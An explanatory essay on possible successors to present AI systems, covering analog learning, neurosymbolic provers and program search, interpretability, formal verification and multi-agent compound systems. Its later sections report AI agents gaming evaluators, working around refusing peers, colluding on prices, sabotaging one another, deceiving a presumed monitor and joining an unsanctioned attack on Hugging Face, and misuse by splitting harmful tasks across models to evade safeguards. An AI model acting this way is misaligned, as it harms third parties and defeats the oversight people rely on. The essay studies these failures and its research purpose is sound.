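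Digital copies can share what they learn much faster. Thousands of them can study different data and then average their weight changes, because a given weight does the same job in every copy. In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits this way. A token of text carries at most 18 bits, so a student model that saw only its teacher's text would need at least 56 billion tokens to receive as much. The student would learn faster if it also saw the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next token.

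The abstract of Hinton's public lecture *Two Paths to Intelligence* (Centre for the Future of Intelligence, 2023) adds that backpropagation scales much better than any method yet found for analog hardware. Hinton concludes that large digital systems are probably far better than brains at acquiring knowledge. In *Mortal Computation* (2023), Ororbia and Friston instead argue that AGI may need mortal computation. The progress of digital models since 2023 favours Hinton's view. Low-power mortal devices still seem more plausible in small robots and sensors, where energy is scarce, than in the leading AI systems.

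### Laws and forecasts that count operations

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are calculations on numbers in a standard digital format. Moving a trained model to an analog chip wouldn't change whether the presumption applies, because the threshold concerns training.

Training inside an analog device would be harder to classify. Adding currents isn't a floating-point operation, so a literal count could miss most of the work. Regulators could estimate how many digital operations would do the same job, but the result would depend on some arbitrary choices. The estimate for Richter and colleagues' sparse model changes by a factor of about four depending on whether skipped operations count. The estimate for a thermodynamic computer depends on how finely one simulates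 the physics, because halving the time step doubles the count. The Act lets the European Commission amend the threshold and classify models on other grounds, but officials would need another way to spot powerful systems early.

Forecasts that predict electricity use from operation counts have a similar weakness, even on existing chips. *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation* (Spyra and Dzwinel, 2025) measured the energy that several learning rules used on an A100. Forward-forward needs no backward pass, yet it used 4.1 to 6.3 times as much energy as backpropagation. Another local method, Mono-Forward, used 12.5% to 19.9% less than backpropagation on the largest networks tested.

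New hardware could make forecasting errors much larger. At 1 picojoule each, 10²⁵ operations take about 2.8 million kilowatt-hours. A chip that used a hundredth of the energy per operation could do 10²⁷ operations with the same electricity, so a forecast of training compute based on power supplies could be too low by a factor of 100. Predicting what models could do would be even harder, because past trends come from networks trained by backpropagation, and a device with another learning rule might gain much more or much less from each extra operation.

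## Would systems that write programs or use symbols be easier to understand?

If a system learned inside an analog chip, people might never be able to read what it had learned. Some researchers instead want to store knowledge as programs, rules or proofs. Karpathy's name generator stores everything it has learned about names in 4,192 numbers, whereas a program could contain the line "after q, write u", which anyone could check or delete.

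Most of these proposals also keep a neural network, which makes them neurosymbolic systems. The network can guide a search through symbols, as in AlphaProof, or write whole programs that a computer then runs, as in AlphaEvolve. It can also help build a library of reusable program parts, as in DreamCoder.

### Searching for a proof

AlphaProof, DeepMind's mathematics program, writes its proofs in Lean, a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. As Hubert, Mehta and colleagues explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025), Lean tracks a proof's assumptions and what remains to be proved. A network with 3 billion weights takes this information as input, suggests next steps and estimates how many more steps the proof will need. A symbolic search tries the suggestions, focusing on the promising ones, and Lean's core program, the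 kernel, checks the finished proof.

AlphaProof loses one point for each proof step during training, which favours short proofs. If a step splits the problem into two parts that need 3 and 7 more steps, only the 7 counts, so the network learns to split problems into parts of similar difficulty. The network first learned from 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics and about 300,000 proof steps written by people. A language model then turned about a million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million formal ones, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove.

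Experts translated the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems into Lean by hand for AlphaProof. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so a Gemini model guessed hundreds of answers and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof solved three problems, each after two to three days of extra training on variations of that problem. AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth, using a language model to suggest extra points or lines to draw and a rule-based program to work out what followed from them. Together, the two systems scored 28 out of 42, one point below gold.

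Provers have advanced quickly since then. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two systems solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, a difficult undergraduate math competition. Another system, Gauss, wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify prize-winning proofs about the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions.

### Evolving programs

With AlphaEvolve, a person supplies a problem description, a simple starting program and code that scores any attempt. Language models edit the better programs, the scoring code evaluates the results, and the best ones are used in the next round. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that this process found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64, and the previous record, from 1969, was 49. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for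 assigning jobs to computers that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

By May 2026 Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to help design its AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). But writing a good evaluator can take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

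### Growing a library

DreamCoder does program synthesis, which means finding a program that meets a specification or fits some examples. It alternates between waking and sleeping, as Ellis, Wong and colleagues describe in *DreamCoder* (2020). While awake, it might see a few lists of numbers next to the same lists in order, and search for a program that turns one into the other. It looks for the program with the highest

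P(examples | program) × P(program | library)

The second factor is larger for shorter programs. During sleep, DreamCoder looks for fragments that recur in its successful programs and moves them into the library if this reduces

length of the library + total length of the programs, rewritten using the library

If a fragment of 10 symbols appears in eight programs, it takes up 80 symbols. As a library function, it would take up 10, plus 1 for each use, or 18 in total. DreamCoder also trains a network during sleep to predict which functions a new task will need. The network trains on programs DreamCoder has found and on "dreams", which are random programs built from the library.

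The library reduces the search by shortening programs, and the network reduces it by narrowing the choices at each step. A program with 5 steps and 20 choices at each has 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible versions. If the network narrows the choices to 4 per step, only 1,024 versions remain. If the same program took 32 steps without the library, even 4 choices per step would leave about 2 × 10¹⁹. DreamCoder's program for sorting a list needs five function calls with the library, and DreamCoder found it in under 10 minutes. Written in the original operations, the program needs 32 calls, and a brute-force search for it would take more than 10⁷² years.

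After learning, DreamCoder solved 79.6% of a set of text-editing problems, up from 3.7%. It also learned 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical examples. To do this, it built basic vector operations, then a general inverse-square formula that it used for both gravity and electric force.

Later systems have language models build the library, and at least one of them hardly used what it stored. LEGO-Prover saves lemmas, small proven results that could help with later proofs. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, ran it with several models and found no lemma that it had copied into more than one successful proof. Each of its attempts also used 6 to 14 times as much computation as an attempt by a simpler method, and its apparent advantage over that method disappeared when both used the same amount. Work on libraries continues with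 *VeriBase* (2026), which builds libraries of theorems about reusable pieces of software.

### Chollet's bet on program synthesis

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC tests, introduced earlier as tests of learning how to learn, around a similar idea. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, such as "reflect the shape and fill the gaps with red", so memorising old rules should help very little.

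Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. A short program can capture a rule exactly from three examples, but there are too many possible programs to try them all. Chollet therefore wants a network to suggest candidates and a symbolic search to do the rest. In *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (2024), Knoop and Chollet argued that deep learning alone wouldn't be enough. Guidance from a network was not yet a clear advantage at that time, since guided search and brute-force search both scored in the 40% range on the first version of ARC-AGI, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024).

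The results since then support only part of this view. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% on the second version, and that the leading entries relied on methods such as training a network further on each puzzle. The strong systems all used a loop in which they proposed a solution, checked it against the examples and revised it. One such loop, built around Gemini 3 Pro, raised the model's score from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists a score of 72.9% for a system in which several commercial models wrote programs and an evaluator chose between them. GPT-6.2 Astra later reached 95.8%.

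Chollet and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought is a kind of program written in ordinary language. If so, Chollet was right that search and checking would matter. But these programs run inside a language model, so they lack the exactness that made symbolic programs attractive.

Chollet still expects explicit programs to prevail. A new lab, Ndea, aims to merge deep learning with program synthesis. The Decoder describes a planned system much like a larger DreamCoder, with a shared library that grows as the system solves problems.

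In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present AlexNot, a smaller project that uses symbols and no neural network. It searches for the shortest program that explains each puzzle. It solved 13.3% of the public puzzles in the second version, taking about 30 seconds per puzzle on an ordinary processor. Combined with the neural network that won the 2025 contest, it scored 31.5% on the contest leaderboard, so the two seem to solve partly different puzzles. Astra's score is about seven times AlexNot's, but people can read AlexNot's reasoning from start to finish.

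### Marcus's case for hybrids

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for combining networks with symbols since the 1990s. In one early demonstration, a network learned to copy binary numbers but was trained only on even ones, which all end in 0. When given an odd number, it still tended to end its copy with 0. A program with the instruction "output = input" doesn't have this problem, because its variable can stand for any number. Marcus claims more generally that networks learn well from data but are unreliable on cases unlike their training, while symbolic systems have the opposite strengths.

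The standard reply is Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, in which he observed that, over decades of AI research, general methods that could use more computation kept overtaking methods that relied on knowledge people had built in. Mathematics is a recent example. In 2024 AlphaProof needed Lean to win a silver medal, but a year later models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary language.

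Marcus can answer that many of the best systems are already hybrids, since a language model that writes a Python program and runs it is using symbols. Sutton's supporters can reply that the model learned when to write code through training, so nobody had to design its use of symbols. Both descriptions fit the same systems, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about what deserves the credit. A neurosymbolic successor may therefore differ only slightly from present models. If it consists of a present model with better tools for writing and checking programs, most findings about that model should still apply.

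### Three tests of legibility

Legibility is how well a person can work out from a system's contents what it will do and why. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) divides this into three tests: whether a person can work through the whole model by hand in a reasonable time, whether each part has a meaning that a person can understand, and whether people understand the procedure that produced the model.

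A very short set of rules can pass all three. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gives an example from criminal justice. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Florida, they were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula. The algorithm that found the rules can also prove that no other list of the same kind does better on the data, by a measure that rewards accuracy and brevity.

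Cyc is much harder to understand. Its developers began writing common-sense knowledge in formal logic in 1984, and it now holds tens of millions of rules and facts. Each is readable, but reading 25 million of them at ten seconds each would take about 35 years of full-time work. Even then, the reader would know little about how the statements interact, because 25 million statements form about 300 trillion pairs.

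| | Can a person work through it all? | Do the parts make sense? | Do people understand how it was made? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudin's arrest rules | Yes, in seconds | Yes | Yes |
| Cyc | No | Mostly, one at a time | Yes, people wrote most of it |
| Gauss's 200,000-line proof | No | Often, but the purpose of a step may be unclear | Only partly, since a network chose many of the steps |

By these tests, a small neural network can be easier to understand than a large rule base, as Lipton pointed out. The choice of vocabulary matters as much as the use of symbols. DreamCoder's two sorting programs do the same thing and both are fully explicit, but people can read the five-call version as "take the largest number, then the next largest, and so on". Ellis and colleagues describe the 32-call version as cryptic.

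### Does explicit code help in practice?

Rudin argues that developers should use interpretable models for important decisions, instead of black boxes with explanations added afterwards. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it, and any other explanation will sometimes be wrong about what the black box is doing. Rudin also argues that interpretable models don't have to be less accurate. There is good evidence for this when the data consist of a few meaningful quantities, such as a person's age and number of offences, but nobody has found a short list of rules that can hold a conversation.

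Another approach is to train a network and then turn it into code. Michaud and colleagues tried this in *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024) with very small recurrent networks. A network that adds binary numbers one digit at a time, for example, has to remember whether it is carrying a one. Their program looked for simple states like this in the network's activity, found formulas for how the states change, and wrote the result in Python. It succeeded on 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4, asked to write the programs directly, solved 30, and the two methods together solved 43. This approach works only if the network has learned a compact algorithm, and a language model's knowledge of French cooking probably can't be reduced to one.

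AlphaEvolve writes larger programs, and how easily people could interpret them depended on how it was used. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried it on 67 mathematical problems. In "generalizer mode", a program has to construct a solution for problems of any size, and the results were sometimes clear enough to inspire new mathematics. In "search mode", a program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. This worked better for setting records, but the final result was often a chain of specialised search programs that people couldn't easily interpret, though they could still study the solution itself. Georgiev and colleagues also got more general and readable programs by showing AlphaEvolve less data, limited to small cases.

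*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of four similar systems. The most common kind of edit adjusted numerical settings. On mathematical problems, the best program typically grew by a third over a run, while its count of numerical constants grew by 70%. A reader can see that a program multiplies something by 0.37, but the only reason for that number may be that 0.36 scored worse. About 30% of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier, so the edit history doesn't follow a clear line of reasoning either.

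People also have to find time to read AI-written code and judge it well. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker and colleagues at the evaluation group METR gave 16 developers a total of 246 real tasks on software they knew well. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, partly because they had to review and correct its work, but they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools are now out of date, and the study didn't measure how many errors the developers missed. Still, the results give reason to doubt people's own impression of how well a review is going.

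Experts can review machine-written proofs if there are only a few of them. AlphaEvolve found new constructions for a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, and Deep Think wrote proofs about their size. AlphaProof translated one of these proofs, for three dimensions, into Lean. The proofs for four and five dimensions were too hard for AlphaProof, so mathematicians checked them by hand. The reviewers included Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, and few projects can get a reviewer with his expertise.

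### Checking without reading

Lean removes the need for this kind of review. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms, even if the proof is 200,000 lines long and nobody can follow it. People have to trust the kernel and read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, but they don't have to read the proof. Engineers can check some hardware in the same way. AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary parts from a circuit that multiplies matrices, and Google put the change into a future chip only after tests confirmed that the circuit still computed the right function. In 2026 Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, called another of AlphaEvolve's circuit designs counterintuitive, but Google built that one into its chips too.

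However, a proof guarantees only the statement proved, and it is easy to state the wrong thing. Suppose we ask for a program that sorts lists and require a proof that its output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. We also have to require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Similarly, the automatic translation of AlphaProof's training problems into Lean didn't always preserve their meaning. A proof of a mistranslated problem was still useful for training, but it wouldn't help someone who wanted the original problem solved.

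Ordinary tests leave more room for error than proofs do, because they cover only some cases. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited gaps in its evaluator. In some cases, a function had to be positive everywhere, but the evaluator checked only certain points. The function cos(20πx), for example, would pass a check at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, where it equals 1, even though it equals −1 halfway between those points. Pelleriti and colleagues found a similar problem in programming contests when they rescored programs on hidden tests. In one system's run on one contest problem, the public score had improved, but the hidden-test result was 1,610 rating points worse.

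Proofs are also still hard to produce for ordinary software. The Kempner Institute's *Formal Disco* (2026) explains that language models, especially open-weight ones, struggle with programming languages that support proofs, largely because people have written few verified programs to train them on.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending this kind of checking from theorems to actions in the world. Their framework has three components. A world model describes, in mathematical form, how an AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then has to produce a proof, which others can check, that

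P(specification violated | AI's behaviour, world model) ≤ ε

where ε is the largest risk that people will accept. For the warehouse robot with the stop button, the world model would cover how people and boxes move. The specification might say that the robot never hits anyone and never blocks the button. Before the robot carried out a plan, the verifier would have to prove that the plan kept the risk below ε. Nobody would need to understand the network that proposed the plan.

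This method is attractive because it doesn't depend on how the AI works, so it would carry over to almost any successor. A verifier could check plans from a present model, a brain-like system or an analog device in the same way.

Critics reply that it moves the difficulty into the world model and the specification. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, and that we have no models of people, bodies or societies accurate enough to support strong guarantees about them. A simple bound shows how much this matters:

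P(harm) ≤ ε + P(the world model or specification is wrong in a way that matters)

Suppose the verifier proves that the risk is below one in a million, but there is a 2% chance that the model leaves out something important. Then the overall guarantee is only that the risk is below about 2%, and a better proof wouldn't lower that figure.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. A world model only has to include everything that could happen, rather than predict exactly what will. The robot's model might allow for people moving in any direction at up to 3 metres a second. AI systems could help to write such models, and a monitor could switch to a simple backup controller if the world stopped matching the model. But the more possibilities a model allows, the fewer plans the verifier can approve, and a robot that had to be safe whatever anyone did might not be allowed to move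 at all.

It is harder to make the specification cautious. "Don't hit anyone" has a fairly clear physical meaning, but nobody knows how to define "don't manipulate anyone" mathematically. LeCun's built-in costs and Byrnes's search for a kind reward have the same problem. The framework is therefore most convincing for software, circuits and some machinery, where engineers can already say exactly what they want, and much less convincing for an AI that gives advice or runs a company.

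### The part that stays opaque

Each of the three main designs contains a network that proposes the steps or programs, and being able to read its output tells us little about the network itself. A Lean proof records which step AlphaProof took, but not why the network suggested it. We don't need to know why to check that the proof is correct, because Lean's kernel rejects every invalid step.

The network's tendency to write some programs more than others matters much more when the check is incomplete. Suppose a thousand programs could pass a set of tests, and ten of them contain a serious flaw that the tests miss. If the network were equally likely to write any of them, the flaw would appear 1% of the time. But a network that had learned to prefer shortcuts might write one of the ten far more often, and the test results would look the same.

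AlphaEvolve's programs are written by Gemini models, so what researchers have learned about reward hacking and deception in present models should carry over, as should methods for studying these models, such as sparse autoencoders. A successor closer to DreamCoder would have no habits picked up from human text, because its network would learn from programs that the system itself had found or made up. But more of its knowledge would be in its library, where people could read it.

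Even a readable program can rely on a neural network. Georgiev and colleagues also let AlphaEvolve write programs that call a language model while they run. Someone could understand every line of such a program and still not know what it would do, because its behavior depends on the model's output.

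## When does a system of many models behave unlike the models in it?

AlphaEvolve is a compound system. *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a system that does AI tasks with several interacting parts, such as repeated calls to a model, a search engine or other tools. It cites a finding by the software company Databricks that 60% of applications built on language models looked up documents before answering, and 30% chained several steps together. By 2025, well-known products were running several copies of a model at once. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) lists Grok 4 Heavy, whose agents work in parallel on the same question, and Claude Code, which hands parts of a job to sub-agents.

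Every model in such a system can be an ordinary present model. Engineers could therefore build a successor without changing an architecture, a learning rule or a single weight, and everything researchers had learned about the inside of each model would still be true. What changes is the text that each model reads:

action of one agent = f(its task, messages from the other agents)

Here f is the same network the developer tested. Developers mostly test it on requests from people, but in a team much of its input comes from other models, which are partly responding to what f wrote earlier. So researchers could know a lot about f and still not know what the team will do.

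### Ten steps and a checker

A team's ability can be much lower or higher than its members'. Suppose a job has ten steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the whole job succeeds with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Now add a second model that checks each step, catches 80% of errors and allows one retry. If it never rejects correct work, the chance that a step ends up right is

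0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988

and 0.988¹⁰ is about 0.89. The checker has cut the failure rate from 40% to 11%, although the model doing the work is no better than before.

This calculation assumes that the retry is independent of the first attempt. If the model failed because it misread an ambiguous instruction, it will probably misread it again. If retries work only half the time, the job succeeds 74% of the time. A checker that is a copy of the same model may misread the instruction too. If it catches only 20% of errors, the success rate falls further, to 63%, and the checker barely helps.

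Correlation between steps has the opposite effect. If steps failed only when one misunderstanding ruined all ten, the job would succeed 95% of the time even without a checker. If no two steps ever failed in the same run, it would succeed only 50% of the time. An engineer who knows only that each step is 95% reliable can't tell where in that range the system's success rate lies.

Copies of one model tend to make the same choices. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their version the same name. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. The consequences were worse when the agents shared a scarce resource. Agents that had to submit jobs to a system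 with limited capacity all sent requests constantly, and in one run the system accepted only 117 of their 2.4 million requests. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and come from different developers.

### One model in two setups

Even a single model can gain a lot from the software around it. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the third ARC test in one setup and 100% in another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference, using the previous version of the model. In the standard setup, the model decides what to write in its notes as it explores each game, and the notes are all it keeps of its reasoning. In the adapted setup, the software also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long.

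| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The setup made more difference than the amount of reasoning, and the adapted runs were cheaper at every level. OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the test software discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record reached 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth.

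ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score, because the standard setup compares models under the same conditions, while the adapted one measures what a model can do with its developer's own tools. The adapted score usually matters more for a test of dangerous abilities. A tester who used the standard setup at high effort would have measured Astra's score on these games as 55%, while a customer with the right software could have had a system that scored nearly 100%.

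### When extra agents help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins up their answers. In a centralised team, one agent assigns the work and checks it. In a decentralised team, all the agents discuss the problem, and a hybrid team has a coordinator and some direct discussion. The study tested 260 combinations of these arrangements with nine models and six sets of tasks. The single agent got proportionally more rounds of reasoning, so that teams couldn't score higher just by doing more work. The table gives the change from the single agent's average score for five of the six sets.

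| Task | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software bugs | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

These are relative changes. In financial analysis, a centralised team raised the score from 34.9% to 63.1%, because its agents could look into regulation, news and company accounts at the same time. Crafting an object in Minecraft is a short sequence of steps, each depending on the last. A single agent could look up the recipe for a wall, place the stones and finish in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although both were instantly available. It used up its budget on messages.

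Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to do worse than a single agent once that agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less left to gain and coordination takes just as much work. However, on office tasks, where a single agent already scored 62.9%, decentralised teams still did slightly better.

The study reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the number of tokens used, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. But the teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

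Running more agents also takes more tokens. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents built web applications, and token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight. Larger teams used more tokens both per agent and in total.

Anthropic gave a much larger group of 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. With the model Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Separate agents, each told to search one part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. The group found about three times as many flaws per token, but about half of its finds were in places where the separate agents weren't told to look. Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in the areas that both covered. The group missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found.

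Discussion can also lose information a team already has. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but each agent had private facts that together favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Agents either didn't mention what only they knew or gave way to the apparent consensus, as people in similar experiments often do.

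### How conduct changes in a team

Teams can also behave worse than their members. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared one model with a team of its copies on the same 12 tasks. In ten of the tasks, the model or team acted as a consultancy for a client who wanted higher profits or lower costs, and each case resembled one in which a US regulator had taken action against a company. One client was a regional bank that wanted to earn more, which the lender Countrywide had once done through discriminatory lending. Other models graded the proposals for business value and for how well they followed Claude's published principles.

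Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored higher than a single agent on business value but 2.92 points lower on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. This was partly because a single agent sometimes refused the job, while in a team, when some agents refused, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. If each of five agents independently refuses half the time, and the team works around any that do, the whole team refuses only when all five do, about 3% of the time.

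But refusals explain only about a fifth of the gap. Among proposals that did what the client asked, teams still scored 2.27 points lower. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the division of labour. An agent that handles only the cost analysis doesn't assess who might be harmed, and the agents that do notice a problem fail to correct the rest. Simple reviews by other agents didn't close the gap. Human graders, who didn't know which proposals came from teams, also found the gap. The researchers chose tasks in which ethics and profit conflict, and they don't claim that every model shows the same effect, so we can't infer from the size of the gap how ordinary teams behave.

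Some kinds of misconduct need more than one agent, so testing an agent alone can't reveal them. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a market, where each bought the same goods at the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

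Conflict can arise in the same way. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work, although no instruction mentioned doing harm. Copies of Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, but in most runs with two older models, either one copy locked the others out or the fight never ended.

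*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude models began to lie and form illegal cartels in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents. When it left that training out of a later model, the behaviour disappeared. So a group's conduct depends on what its members have learned, even when that conduct becomes visible only in the group.

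### What a test of one agent could have predicted

Hammond and colleagues warned in 2025 that groups of agents might develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual", a phrase Anderson quotes. The clearest real case so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents separate computer-security tasks and meant them to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them shared an unsanctioned message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nearly all were copies of one unreleased research model.

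Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had, by mistake, received tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. A developer could have predicted that they would look for one by giving a single agent an impossible task. The developer could also have shown a lone agent a fake message board full of requests for help to test whether it joined in, but would first have had to imagine that there might be such a board.

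It is much harder to see how a test of one agent could have predicted the scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent in 1,000 would start an attack by itself and that nearly all the others would join an attack already under way. A developer who tested 100 agents separately would have only a 10% chance of seeing even one attack. Among 1,200 agents in contact with each other, the chance that at least one starts an attack is

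1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

and then most of the 1,200 take part. The real events had a similar shape. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part until one of them found a way to read Hugging Face's files, and the share then rose quickly to over 90%. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but thought it would help the group's research and were inclined to help their peers. Anderson adds a reason not to generalise from this to all agents. An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so those who met there were the ones most likely to join.

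METR also thinks the agents together reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably wouldn't have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances so that others could learn from the results. An agent with one task and nobody to inform has no reason to do that. METR is cautious about the comparison with a single agent because it didn't run the experiments that would confirm it, and some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

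The group made a correlated error like those described earlier. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed that a program would read their records and disqualify any agent that had cheated. They spent days trying to deceive this program, and they carried out the attack mainly to learn how it worked. OpenAI had never set up such a check. The agents had all drawn the same wrong conclusion from the same research paper, and more than a thousand of them together were no better at noticing the mistake than one would have been.

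### Dangerous abilities from ordinary parts

Google DeepMind's safety plan, by Shah and colleagues, describes a further problem, which it credits to the researcher Eric Drexler. A dangerous ability might come from a combination of components that other people can easily rebuild. Even if a developer trained its own model to refuse harmful requests, monitored its customers and kept its weights secret, someone could then still get the ability by building the same system from other parts.

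People have already combined models to get around safeguards. Jones and others, cited by Shen and colleagues, showed that someone can get harmful results from individually safe models by splitting a task between them. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had done something similar using only its model, Claude. As Anderson describes it, one copy of Claude divided a spying campaign into tasks that looked harmless, and other copies carried them out. Anthropic could see all the tasks because they passed through its service. If they had gone to five models from five companies, each company would have seen only part of the campaign.

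The seriousness of Drexler's problem depends on how much of a system's ability comes from the arrangement of its models and how much from the best model. Present evidence suggests that the model still matters a great deal. Anthropic gave the same forum and the same 15 projects to agents running two different models. The agents running Opus 4.8 found 41 security flaws, while those running Mythos Preview found 266. Kim and colleagues found that stronger models did better on average in every team design. Safeguards on the strongest models therefore still block a good deal, at least until models that anyone can download catch up.

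CSET's *AI System to Model Innovation*, a policy paper from Georgetown University, suggests that new compound systems can be early indicators of what leading models will later do. If engineers can get an ability today only by combining many calls to a model, a later model may have that ability on its own.

### Predicting the whole from its parts

Compound systems are in some ways the most predictable kind of successor, because in principle their behaviour follows from the models, the connections and the instructions. Engineers who have measured how often a checker shares the worker's mistakes can use that rate to calculate the system's reliability. Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to features such as the number of tools a task needs, how well a single agent does the task and how much the agents communicate. For combinations they had held back, the model picked the best design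 87% of the time.

It was much worse at predicting the scores themselves, accounting for only about 37% of the variation between them. Knowing which design is best is enough for a company choosing how to organise its agents, but someone who needs to know whether a system can do a particular dangerous thing has to predict the level of its ability.

A system's behavior may depend less on how its models are arranged than one would expect. Shen and colleagues varied which agents in their consultancy could email each other, and the proposals' scores stayed much the same. If that holds more widely, developers could learn about many arrangements by testing a few.

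People can also read what passes between the parts more easily than the activity inside a network. Zaharia and colleagues gave control as one reason to build compound systems, since a developer can filter a model's output or check its facts before anything else happens. They also advised developers to record every intermediate step. METR used records of this kind to reconstruct the July attack, drawing on about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the message board.

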